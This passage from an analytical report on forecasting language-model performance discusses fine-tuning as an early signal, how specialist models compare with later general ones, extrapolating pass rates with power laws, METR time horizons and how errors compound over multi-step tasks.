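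Conversely, when the researchers tested MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' lead fell to 0.8 points. Most of the apparent progress on MMLU at a given level of compute was therefore progress at answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers had no similarly simple change of format to test on GSM8K, so it is less clear what the newer models had learned there.

#### A second confirmation of the shift

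The experiment also supports Snell and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning moves the emergence point. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this shift in terms of compute across several families of older models, using fine-tuning questions that did not come from MMLU.

| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which MMLU scores began to rise (operations) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
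| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 |

After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, models began to succeed with about a twenty-third of the compute they had needed before. A straight line also fit accuracy against log compute better, with an R-squared of 0.95, up from 0.63 before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning smaller models makes it easier to forecast how well a larger model will do after fine-tuning. For example, all the Pythia models performed at chance on MMLU and GSM8K when prompted, so their scores gave no reason to expect that a larger Pythia would do better. After fine-tuning, the Pythia models followed nearly the same upward trend as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families.

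### What the comparison means for a forecast

An older model's score after fine-tuning was a good estimate of how a newer model with the same compute would score without fine-tuning. Averaged over many models, the estimates were too high by 1.3 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K. The comparison was retrospective, but it is the most direct evidence that gains from fine-tuning and gains between model generations can be about the same size.

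The newer models were probably better because their developers had trained them on similar tasks, so both groups had received much the same training. This limits how widely the match applies, because a forecast based on it is partly a forecast of what developers will choose to train on.

That assumption is reasonable for school maths, multiple-choice tests and popular programming languages, since developers compete on these. It is much less reasonable for the software team, whose old programming language appears in no well-known benchmark.

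The comparison also held compute constant, while a new generation usually has more of it. Extra compute can improve performance on tasks the developer never considered. The software team might therefore see some progress even if the developer pays no special attention to the team's language, but the match in the table above can't be used to predict how much.

The older models also received tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while a product team may have a few hundred. A gain from 100,000 examples may still be a good forecast if the developer of the next model includes a similar amount of material in pretraining.

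Fine-tuning also helped newer models much less than older ones, presumably because the newer models had already had similar training. A small gain can therefore mean that a model has already learned most of what it can from such examples. If the software team compares gains across two generations, it should report the prompted and fine-tuned pass rates as well as the difference. For example, if fine-tuning raised the pass rate from 5% to 40% in one generation and from 35% to 42% in the next, the newer model would show a smaller gain despite being better prepared for the task.

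Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could not see most developers' pretraining data, so they inferred the cause of the newer models' lead from the way it disappeared. Their experiment with the older models shows that task training is enough to produce such a lead. It does not prove that every newer model gained its lead that way, since other improvements may have given them some of the same skills.

### Comparing models by their potential

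If developers prepare their models for different tasks, a model's prompted score on a benchmark reflects both its general capability and its preparation for that benchmark. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) describes an attempt to separate the two by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training set before testing it. The researchers call the resulting performance the model's potential.

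The researchers used 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion weights. For each combination of model and benchmark, they tried three training settings and kept the version that scored best on separate validation questions, leaving 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed.

Their measure was Kendall's tau. For two rankings without ties, it is

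τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they agree on half of the pairs of models, as unrelated rankings would on average. The average across benchmarks rose from 0.52 with prompting to 0.76 after fine-tuning, so two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better roughly 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

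Some changes were much larger than average. The average tau between NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without answer choices, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 before fine-tuning to 0.74 after. The tau between the two maths benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so before fine-tuning, even tests of similar skills had produced considerably different rankings of the models.

Zhang and colleagues also used principal component analysis, a standard method, to look for a common factor behind all the scores. One factor accounted for 70% of the variation in prompted scores and 86% after fine-tuning. Among the Qwen models alone, it accounted for 93% after fine-tuning. The factor closely followed pretraining compute.

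This suggests that a model's potential on one ordinary language task is closely related to its potential on others. A forecaster with little data on a new task could therefore learn from how well the same models respond to fine-tuning on other tasks. But a future model's prompted pass rate also depends on how well its developer has prepared it for the task, which a measure of potential is designed to exclude.

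Perplexity gave similar results. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and technical discussions from 2025, after the release of all the models, and measured how well each base model predicted them before fine-tuning. The ranking by perplexity agreed well with the rankings on the 24 benchmarks after fine-tuning (average tau 0.78). Perplexity was not a reliable guide for models that had already been through instruction training.

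This seems to contradict Zeng and colleagues, whose predictions from perplexity were worse than chance. The results probably differ because Zeng and colleagues' models were all the same size, while Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary models from 70 million to 14 billion weights. Perplexity can distinguish a weak model from a much stronger one even when it doesn't show which of two similar models with different training is better.

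The choice of benchmarks may also have made the agreement look better than it generally is. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Most of the remaining benchmarks were multiple-choice, and only two required the model to write its own answer. The software team's task is quite different, since it involves long programs and strict tests.

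Agreement about rankings is also less informative than a forecast of pass rates. The same model could rank first on every benchmark even if it succeeded on 90% of one task and 2% of another. The team needs the actual pass rate to decide whether a translation tool will work.

### Forecasts checked against later models

The APPS forecast came closest to being tested on a later model, but its condition was never met. Dominguez-Olmedo et al. and Zhang et al. studied existing models retrospectively, and the SWE-bench abstract reports no results for a later model. The evidence for forecasting the next generation from fine-tuning gains is therefore retrospective.

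Researchers have used other methods to make dated forecasts of model performance. One forecast, listed in *All Science Papers* by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, predicted success rates on SWE-bench Verified at the beginning of 2026 of 87% for the best systems and 54% for general systems with little effort at elicitation. The researchers used models' release dates to predict a general capability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark result. The forecast is easy to check because it gives a date and a number, but it did not use fine-tuning, so its outcome would not test the methods here.

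A fine-tuning forecast should also state the required pass rate, the prompt and tools, which later models count, and whether it assumes the same pretraining data. Without that last condition, a forecast like the one for APPS can become impossible to check as soon as the developer changes the data.

The software team can run its own small retrospective test by fine-tuning the previous generation of its model on the translation task, using the result to predict the current model's prompted pass rate, and comparing the prediction with the 5% it measured. The team should choose its prediction method before making the comparison, because it already knows the answer. Repeating the test on several unrelated tasks would show whether the method tends to predict progress too early or too late for the models the team uses.

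## Fine-tuned specialist models and the general models that followed

Companies have fine-tuned many models for particular jobs, and later general models can be run on the same tests. A useful comparison requires a model's score before fine-tuning, its score afterwards, and the scores of later general models that had no special training. If a general model reaches the fine-tuned score, the months between the two results show how far ahead the specialist was.

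Four specialist models often come up in this context. OpenAI trained o1-ioi for programming contests and a small model, o1-mini, to find the genes behind rare diseases. The financial data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, and OpenPipe, which makes tools for training models, built an agent that answers questions from a user's email.

| Specialist and test | Before special training | Specialist | General model | Time between them |
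|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, programming contest rating | 1673 | 1807, or 2214 with a hand-written strategy | o3: 2724 | About 3 months |
| o1-mini, rare-disease genes | about 17% | 31% | o1: 25% | None |
| BloombergGPT, questions about financial reports | No such version | 43% | GPT-4: 76% | None |
| OpenPipe's agent, email questions | Well below o3 | 96% | o3: 90% | None |

Of the four specialists, only o1-ioi can be compared with a general model that came later. It competed in September 2024, and OpenAI announced o3's contest rating that December. The other three were compared with general models that were already available or came out at about the same time, so those results can't show how long a specialist's lead lasts.

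### From o1-ioi to o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest with six problems, each divided into subtasks that earn points. Contestants in 2024 could submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counted.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI built its contest entry. The company continued training o1, a general reasoning model, with reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. It also trained the model to write its answers in the contest's format.

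OpenAI's engineers then wrote a strategy for choosing submissions. The model produced 10,000 programs for each subtask and generated test inputs to run them on. The system grouped programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted programs from the top-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The later model, o3, used no such strategy. The researchers gave it each problem whole, had it write 1,024 solutions, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation.

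| Model | Submissions per problem | Method of selection | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | Random | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-written strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | None | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation used | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points, so o1-ioi wrote programs good enough for gold but could not pick them out within 50 submissions. Its score with 10,000 submissions was a much better guide to o3's result than its actual contest score. This fits the earlier finding by Kang and colleagues that success over many attempts helps to predict the result of further training, although it is only one case.

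OpenAI also found that o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a simpler but slower program and compared the two programs' outputs.

The results for the competition site Codeforces include o1 without its extra training, which is missing from the main Olympiad results. OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests and calculated a rating for each system. o1 was rated 1673, and the additional training raised this to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, the full strategy raised it to 2214, and o3 reached 2724.

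Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of finishing ahead. In log-odds against a fixed opponent, fine-tuning added about 0.8, the hand-written strategy for choosing among answers added 2.3, and the move to o3 added another 2.9. Most of the specialist's advantage therefore came from the strategy. A forecaster who knew only the gain from fine-tuning would have had little reason to expect an improvement as large as o3's.

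o3's advantage may also reflect more practice at similar tasks rather than greater general ability, because OpenAI had given it more reinforcement learning than o1. But o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that the improvement extended beyond contests.

The version of o3 tested on the Olympiad problems had newer training data than the one tested on Codeforces. OpenAI reports that the Olympiad still took place after the newer version's training cut-off and that a search found no leaked problems.

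### Specialists against models of the same generation

In its December 2024 rare-disease demonstration, OpenAI gave models a list of a patient's symptoms and asked them to rank the genes most likely to be responsible. The grader gave partial credit if the right gene was on the list but not first. The training set had about 1,100 cases from published case reports, and it included none of the correct genes from the validation cases.

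In a test of about 200 cases, o1-mini ranked the right gene first about 17% of the time before fine-tuning and 31% after. The larger o1, which OpenAI had launched the day before, scored 25%. The fine-tuned model's gain over the original o1-mini is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over o1 is less certain, because a 95% interval for a six-point difference on 200 cases runs from about −3 to +15 points.

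The right gene was often further down the list. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains*, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was as high as 45% when a correct gene anywhere on the list counted.

*Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025) describes a similar experiment with open models. The model received the name of a disease or trait and a list of candidate genes to rank. Reinforcement fine-tuning on about 600 examples raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 24% to 50%. This was about the same as the accuracy of an untuned model with 70 billion weights (48%).

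However, in 36% of its original answers, the small model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before listing any genes. Asking it to reason in 200 words or fewer raised its accuracy to 38% without any training. That instruction could therefore account for more than half of the apparent gain from fine-tuning, and a forecaster who attributed the whole gain to hidden medical ability would have been misled.

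OpenAI has since used a newer reasoning model to re-examine unsolved rare-disease cases. That model used genetic analysis results as well as patients' symptoms, so its performance does not show how a later model would do on the 2024 test.

The email agent has a similar gap in its record. In *How to Train Your Agent*, OpenPipe's Corbitt (2025) reported 96% accuracy for a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 90% for prompted o3. The fine-tuned model made 60% fewer errors than o3, a difference of about 1.0 in log-odds. Before fine-tuning, it scored well below the prompted models.

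The test used emails from Enron, an energy company whose messages became public in a fraud case. One language model wrote the questions and reference answers, and another judged the agents' replies. ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025) reports about 4,000 questions, with 20 inboxes for training and 8 for testing. Separate inboxes make it harder to succeed by memorising emails, but the training and test questions still came from the same process, so the specialist had practised on that kind of question and o3 had not.

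These are OpenPipe's own figures, and the company sells the kind of training it was demonstrating. A later general model would have little room to improve on 96%, especially if some of the reference answers are wrong.

The specialist could still be worth using even if a general model matched its accuracy, because it could be cheaper to run. Corbitt put the cost of 1,000 searches at $55 with o3 and $8 with the smaller o4-mini, and said the fine-tuned model cost about a tenth as much as o4-mini. Training it took about $80 of computing and a week of an experienced engineer's time.

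### BloombergGPT and smaller financial models

Bloomberg trained its 50-billion-weight model from scratch instead of fine-tuning an existing one. According to *BloombergGPT* (2023), 51% of the training data was financial, including news, company filings and press releases. There is no earlier version to compare the model with, so nobody can measure how much the financial text added to its performance.

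Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared its published scores with those of general models and of much smaller models that other researchers had fine-tuned for a single task. The table gives accuracy in the last row and F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false answers, in the other rows.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model fine-tuned for the task |
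|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment about a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Relations between names in company filings | Not tested | 47 | 56 |
| Conversational questions with calculations | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks on which both were tested. GPT-4 came out in the same month as Bloomberg's paper, so BloombergGPT was behind on most of these tasks from the start. BloombergGPT had done much better than older general models on some of them, beating the best of those models by 22 points on the second sentiment test. Li and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have done better because they were larger.

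The result for finding names is less certain. Li and colleagues used only 98 test samples, and GPT-4's score rose from 36 to 57 when they put 20 solved examples in the prompt. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 83% on this kind of task, against 61% for BloombergGPT.

The small fine-tuned models offer a better test of whether general models catch up, since some were several years old. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to show its reasoning, it clearly beat FinQANet, a 2021 model for answering financial questions. On single questions, GPT-4 scored 78% and FinQANet 69%. GPT-4 also roughly matched FinBERT, a 2019 sentiment model, but the specialist models for headlines, names and relations still did much better.

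The model for finding names had been trained on documents similar to those in the test. When Li and colleagues instead used the same type of model trained on a general collection, the score fell from 83 to 17. The first model's success depended heavily on training with text and labels like those in the test.

FinBERT appears to have kept or regained its lead in newer tests. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) reports 97.2% accuracy for FinBERT and 93.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 2,264 sentences from Financial PhraseBank, the collection used for the news-sentiment test above. But FinBERT was trained on Financial PhraseBank, as *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026) points out, so its training data may have included many of those sentences.

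FinBERT-Tone's developers fine-tuned it on analysts' reports instead, and it scored 91.7%, slightly below Claude. FinBERT's lead is therefore weak evidence that general models still lag at judging financial sentiment.

### Specialists that kept their lead

Some specialists have stayed ahead of much newer models. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested relation extraction, in which a model labels how two things in a text are related, choosing from a fixed list. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from 2024, averaged 0.844 across seven datasets, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

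The specialist had two solved examples in its prompt, while the general models had none. The examples did not explain the difference, since another fine-tuned version of the same small model scored 0.821 without them and beat the general models on all seven datasets. The general models received the list of permitted relations, but they might have done better with examples of how to apply it.

The benefit of fine-tuning is clearer in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), where a specialist model sorted sensitive documents into 51 subcategories. It beat general models by 15 to 20 percentage points on the main test and by 7.4 points on real data from outside that test.

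The specialist scored 8.7 points higher than its base model with a good prompt at choosing the broad category, and 29.2 points higher at keeping to the permitted subcategories. GPT-5 sometimes invented subcategory names. Software that accepts only names from the scheme could prevent some of these errors without improving the model's understanding of documents.

Scores based on wording can exaggerate a fine-tuned model's advantage. *AlignTune* (2026) reports a score of 0.27 for a fine-tuned banking model and 0.01 for GPT-5 on BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, so a correct answer in different words scores badly. The gap might matter to a bank that requires exact templates, but it is poor evidence that GPT-5 understands banking less well.

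Other leads are small enough that they may be due to chance or to the choice of competitor. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples trailed a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B by 3.7 points on a set of 400 test documents and by 3.3 points on a set of 533. If the two models' errors are unrelated, each gap is uncertain by roughly 5 points either way.

*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model with 3 billion weights scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety on social media, just above GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) and below Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846). Whether general models had caught up depends on which one a researcher tested.

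Larger collections of tasks also show that fine-tuned models have outperformed general ones mostly on narrow tasks. *The Fine-tuning Index*, published by Predibase, which sells fine-tuning, reports that small fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 on 85% of 31 tasks. Their advantage tended to be smaller when the answers were longer (a correlation of −0.46). GPT-4 was harder to beat on broad tasks, such as writing code in many programming languages. The comparison does not include later general models.

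### Why some leads last longer

General models caught up most convincingly on tasks where the right answer follows from the problem. For example, a program passes or fails its tests, and a company's profit growth can be calculated from its accounts. Developers can also produce many such problems for practice and grade them automatically. This practice can account for much of the progress between model generations, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for school maths.

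Specialist models kept their lead longer on tasks where people had to choose the labels and decide how to apply them. Two companies might correctly put the same document in different categories because their rules differ. A more capable general model can't infer a company's rules from the document alone. It needs the rules or some examples in its prompt, while a specialist has learned the rules from its training data.

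Consistent with this explanation, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* advises customers to look for tasks on which human experts consistently agree but the best current models do poorly. Experts may agree because they share a convention the model hasn't learned, in which case a later model may also do poorly. They may also agree because the problem has a clear answer that the model can't yet work out, and then a specialist's lead is more likely to be temporary.

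Private data alone doesn't guarantee a fine-tuned model a lasting lead over general models. The facts that OpenPipe's agent needed were in the user's inbox, and any model could look them up with the same search tool. Fine-tuning mainly taught the agent to search efficiently and to report when it had found no answer. General models could improve at both without training on the inbox.

Models that follow instructions better can also remove the need for some specialist models. OpenAI told developers on May 7, 2026 that it was changing its self-serve fine-tuning service, according to the company's *Deprecations*. Existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's forum.

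Tessl quotes OpenAI's explanation for closing the service, which is that newer models are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". This is a reason to expect general models to catch up with fine-tuned ones when a customer can describe the required format in a prompt. It is weaker evidence that they will catch up on tasks that depend on rules nobody has written down. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for closing the service.

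The software team's translation task has features of both groups. Its tests show clearly whether a translation is correct, as in a programming contest, so a general model could learn to write correct translations without knowing anything about the company. But if customers also want the new code to follow their own naming rules and layout, a specialist could keep an advantage in doing that. None of these cases involves a rare programming language, so the team can't use them to estimate how long a general model would take to learn one.

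### Selection, leaks and missing forecasts

The published cases are not a random sample. OpenAI and OpenPipe each had an obvious reason to report their results, in which o3 beat OpenAI's specialist and OpenPipe's specialist beat o3. Corbitt joked in his talk that a win over the leading models was something to gloat about and post online. A team whose fine-tuning failed, or whose specialist lost its lead a month later, would have less to gain from publishing.

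Leaked test questions could bias the results in either direction. FinBERT probably benefited from training on some of its test sentences, but general models may also have seen public benchmarks during pretraining. In the relation-extraction tests, such leaks would have helped the general models, so they would not explain why the specialists won.

These comparisons are also retrospective. None includes a dated forecast of when a general model would match the specialist, such as one based on o1-ioi's scores and made before o3's programming results were known. The comparisons show that later general models sometimes match fine-tuned performance and sometimes don't, but not how often a forecaster would have predicted the outcome correctly.

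A team that wants better evidence could record a forecast when it fine-tunes a model, keep the test questions private, and rerun the full test whenever a new general model comes out. Testing only a sample can change the result. On one of the seven relation-extraction datasets, the general models had seemed to do better in an earlier evaluation on part of the test set. On the full set, the fine-tuned models scored 0.85 to 0.88 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.79.

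## From first successes to reliable performance, and from compute to a date

A model that has just risen above chance still fails nearly every time. In log-odds, going from a 1% pass rate to 5% is a gain of 1.7, and going from 5% to 95% takes another 5.9. The emergence law forecasts the start of this increase. To forecast reliable performance, a developer has to extrapolate a pass rate that is already above zero and then estimate how long the remaining progress will take.

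### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company recorded predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, the 164 short programming problems from the Codex study. The predictions used only models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted this power law:

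−(average of ln p) = α × C^(−k)

Here p is the pass rate on one problem, C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants. As the pass rates approach 100%, both sides approach zero.

Averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to problems the model rarely solves. If a model solves one problem every time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of only 10%. Forecasting how many problems the model will solve therefore takes more than a good forecast of the average logarithm.

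A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the method works only on problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in many attempts. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

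This is stronger evidence than the retrospective tests of the emergence law, because OpenAI made the forecast before the result existed. The forecast also covered a much larger increase in compute. But OpenAI controlled the training of every model involved, and the small models could already solve the problems occasionally.

With little data, a forecast of reliable performance depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose the software team's previous model had a tenth of the current model's compute and a 1% pass rate on the team's program, compared with 5% for the current model. OpenAI's power law and a straight line in log-odds can both fit these two points exactly, but they yield very different estimates of how much more compute the team's task needs.

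| Target pass rate | Extra compute under the power law | Extra compute under a straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 2,500 times | About 60 times |
| 95% | About 3 billion times | About 3,700 times |

The power law in effect predicts that compute alone will never make the tool reliable. To tell which curve is more accurate, the team would need results from several more models, preferably including some with pass rates well above 5%.

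### Measuring pass rates far below 1%

More attempts can supply some of the missing data, because small models that seem to score zero may succeed once in many thousands of tries. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept sampling answers to each problem until one or two had passed, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the model needs K attempts to reach r successes, the estimated pass rate is r/K. With this method, they could measure pass rates of around 0.001%.

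The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion weights, fitted a power law to all but the largest, and used it to predict the largest model's pass rates. They made each forecast twice, once by extrapolating the average pass rate for the whole test and once by extrapolating each problem's pass rate separately and then averaging the results.

| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
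|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Guessing films from emoji, second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Forecasting problem by problem was more accurate in three of the four cases, because easy problems reach high pass rates while hard ones are still near zero. The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the forecast was off by 0.05% of the actual value. On the emoji test, the same method was off by 19%.

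The forecasts also covered only a small increase in compute. Hu and colleagues trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so the largest model used about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. All the pass rates were below 7%, so the experiment did not test forecasts of reliable performance.

A team that copies this method should not stop sampling at the first success. If the true pass rate is 5%, the estimate 1/K, where K is the number of attempts, averages about 16%, because a lucky early success produces a very high figure. Sampling until there are r successes, with r fixed at two or more, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias. The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where guessing often succeeds.

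The software team could use it for translating whole systems of linked programs, a task on which its model has never succeeded. If 30,000 attempts all failed, the team could be fairly confident that the true pass rate was below 0.01%. A few successes would let the team extrapolate a pass rate and perhaps avoid fitting an emergence law.

### Newer methods

OpenAI did not publish enough detail for others to repeat its forecast. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar formula on Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights:

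−ln(pass@k) = E + B × C^(−a)

The constant E allows for a limit that extra compute cannot overcome. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, E was about 2 for a single attempt, which implies that the pass rate would level off near 14%. With 100 attempts per problem, E was close to zero, so the fitted curve had no such limit.

The problems themselves cannot explain the 14% ceiling, because GPT-4 had already solved 92% of them. OpenAI had included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining data. A plateau in a fitted curve may therefore reflect only the limit of one training recipe, and a developer who changes the recipe may exceed it.

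Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formula by predicting the pass rate of the Pythia model trained with the most compute from models trained with less. Forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts were dependable only if the fit included a model with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed a model with at least about a thirtieth. At best, the error was about 10% of −ln(pass@k). For a true pass rate of 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast between 3.7% and 6.7%.

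Several researchers have tried to improve such forecasts by first predicting a smoother quantity. Schaeffer and colleagues used the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution. When they fitted this version of the formula to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, its constants barely changed. Its forecasts were still only about as accurate as those based on compute.

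Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted each model's loss on the correct answers and converted that loss into accuracy. They trained 16 small models to forecast the accuracy of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion weights. The 13-billion-weight model used about 200 times as much compute as the small model that used the most. On four multiple-choice tests, the forecasts were within about 2 percentage points. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, and the forecasts for the science questions in ARC Challenge were 10 to 11 points too low.

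Reasoning tasks are harder to forecast from small models. In one example in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025), the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters on competition maths tended to fall during training, while larger models steadily improved. Koh and colleagues instead measured how well the small model predicted reasoning text written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to tokens to which the stronger model assigned higher probability.

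Across six benchmarks, this measure tracked the scores of models with 13 and 32 billion weights better than the alternatives, with an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Part of that accuracy comes from using test cases from the same training runs as the data for the fit, so many of the predictions fell between known results.

One alternative was to fine-tune the small model at each stage of pretraining and use its score, an idea taken from Snell and colleagues. This was among the worst predictors, along with the small model's ordinary accuracy. The result suggests that a single fine-tuned score from a very small model is a poor basis for predicting a much larger model's pass rate on reasoning tasks. It doesn't refute the emergence law, which requires fine-tuning on several amounts of data and forecasts only the point where success begins.

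### How slowly average success rises

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how success changes as tasks get longer. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then runs each model on each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

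Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR attributed this gap to an unusually flat success curve, in a statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a shorter 50% horizon but a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes.

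The two horizons are enough to calculate the slope of the curve:

log-odds of success = s × log₂(h₅₀ / t)

- t is the time a human needs for the task.
- h₅₀ is the model's 50% horizon.
- s is the gain in log-odds each time the horizon doubles.

A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is 3.4 doublings longer than the 80% horizon, so the slope s is 1.39 / 3.4, or about 0.41. Going from 10% to 90% is a gain of 4.4 in log-odds and would take about 11 doublings if the slope stayed the same.

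How long that takes depends on the pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites evidence that the doubling time fell from about seven months to four in 2024. Average success on tasks of a given length would take about 43 months to rise from 10% to 90% at four months per doubling, and more than six years at seven.

The same calculation for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, gives a faster rise.

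| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min | At least 16 h |
| 80% horizon | 27 min | 3 h 06 min |
| Doublings from 10% to 90% | 10.8 | At least 7.5 |
| Time at four months per doubling | 43 months | At least 30 months |
| Time from 5% to 95% | 58 months | At least 40 months |

The figures for Mythos Preview are minimums because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours, going from 10% to 90% would take 10.7 doublings, almost the same as for Opus 4.5, so the table is only weak evidence that newer models become reliable faster.

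The slope also depends on how METR fits the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that failures on very easy tasks tend to make the curve too flat. For recent models, reasonable alternative assumptions lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, the rise from 10% to 90% success would take 5.7 doublings, or 23 months.

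The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the 50% horizon by 40%. For Opus 4.5, METR's confidence interval extended beyond 20 hours because the older task set had too few long tasks, and METR said it would be surprised if the true horizon were that high.

Forecasts of the horizon itself are easier to check. Before METR published its result for Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used benchmark scores to predict a horizon of about 16 hours. METR then reported "at least 16 hours", which is consistent with the prediction but also with a much longer horizon. Even an exact match would not have tested a forecast of reliable performance.

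### Errors over many steps

Long tasks need very low error rates because one mistake can spoil the whole result. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of completing all of them is q^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets 99% of steps right therefore finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it would have to get about 99.95% of the steps right, which means making about a twentieth as many errors.

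This calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it noticed and fixed half its errors, its success rate on the 100-step task would rise from 37% to 61%. Better recovery was the main benefit of reinforcement fine-tuning in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. A general model that improves in the same way could therefore become reliable without getting many more steps right the first time.

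Some steps are also harder than others. Hu and colleagues proved that if the success rate of each step follows their power law, success on the whole task rises more slowly than the law predicts. The easy steps produce most of the early improvement, and later the hardest ones limit success on the whole task. For the software team, a model might learn to translate ordinary calculations perfectly and still fail on every program that uses an unusual file format.

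### Why one task can improve faster than the average

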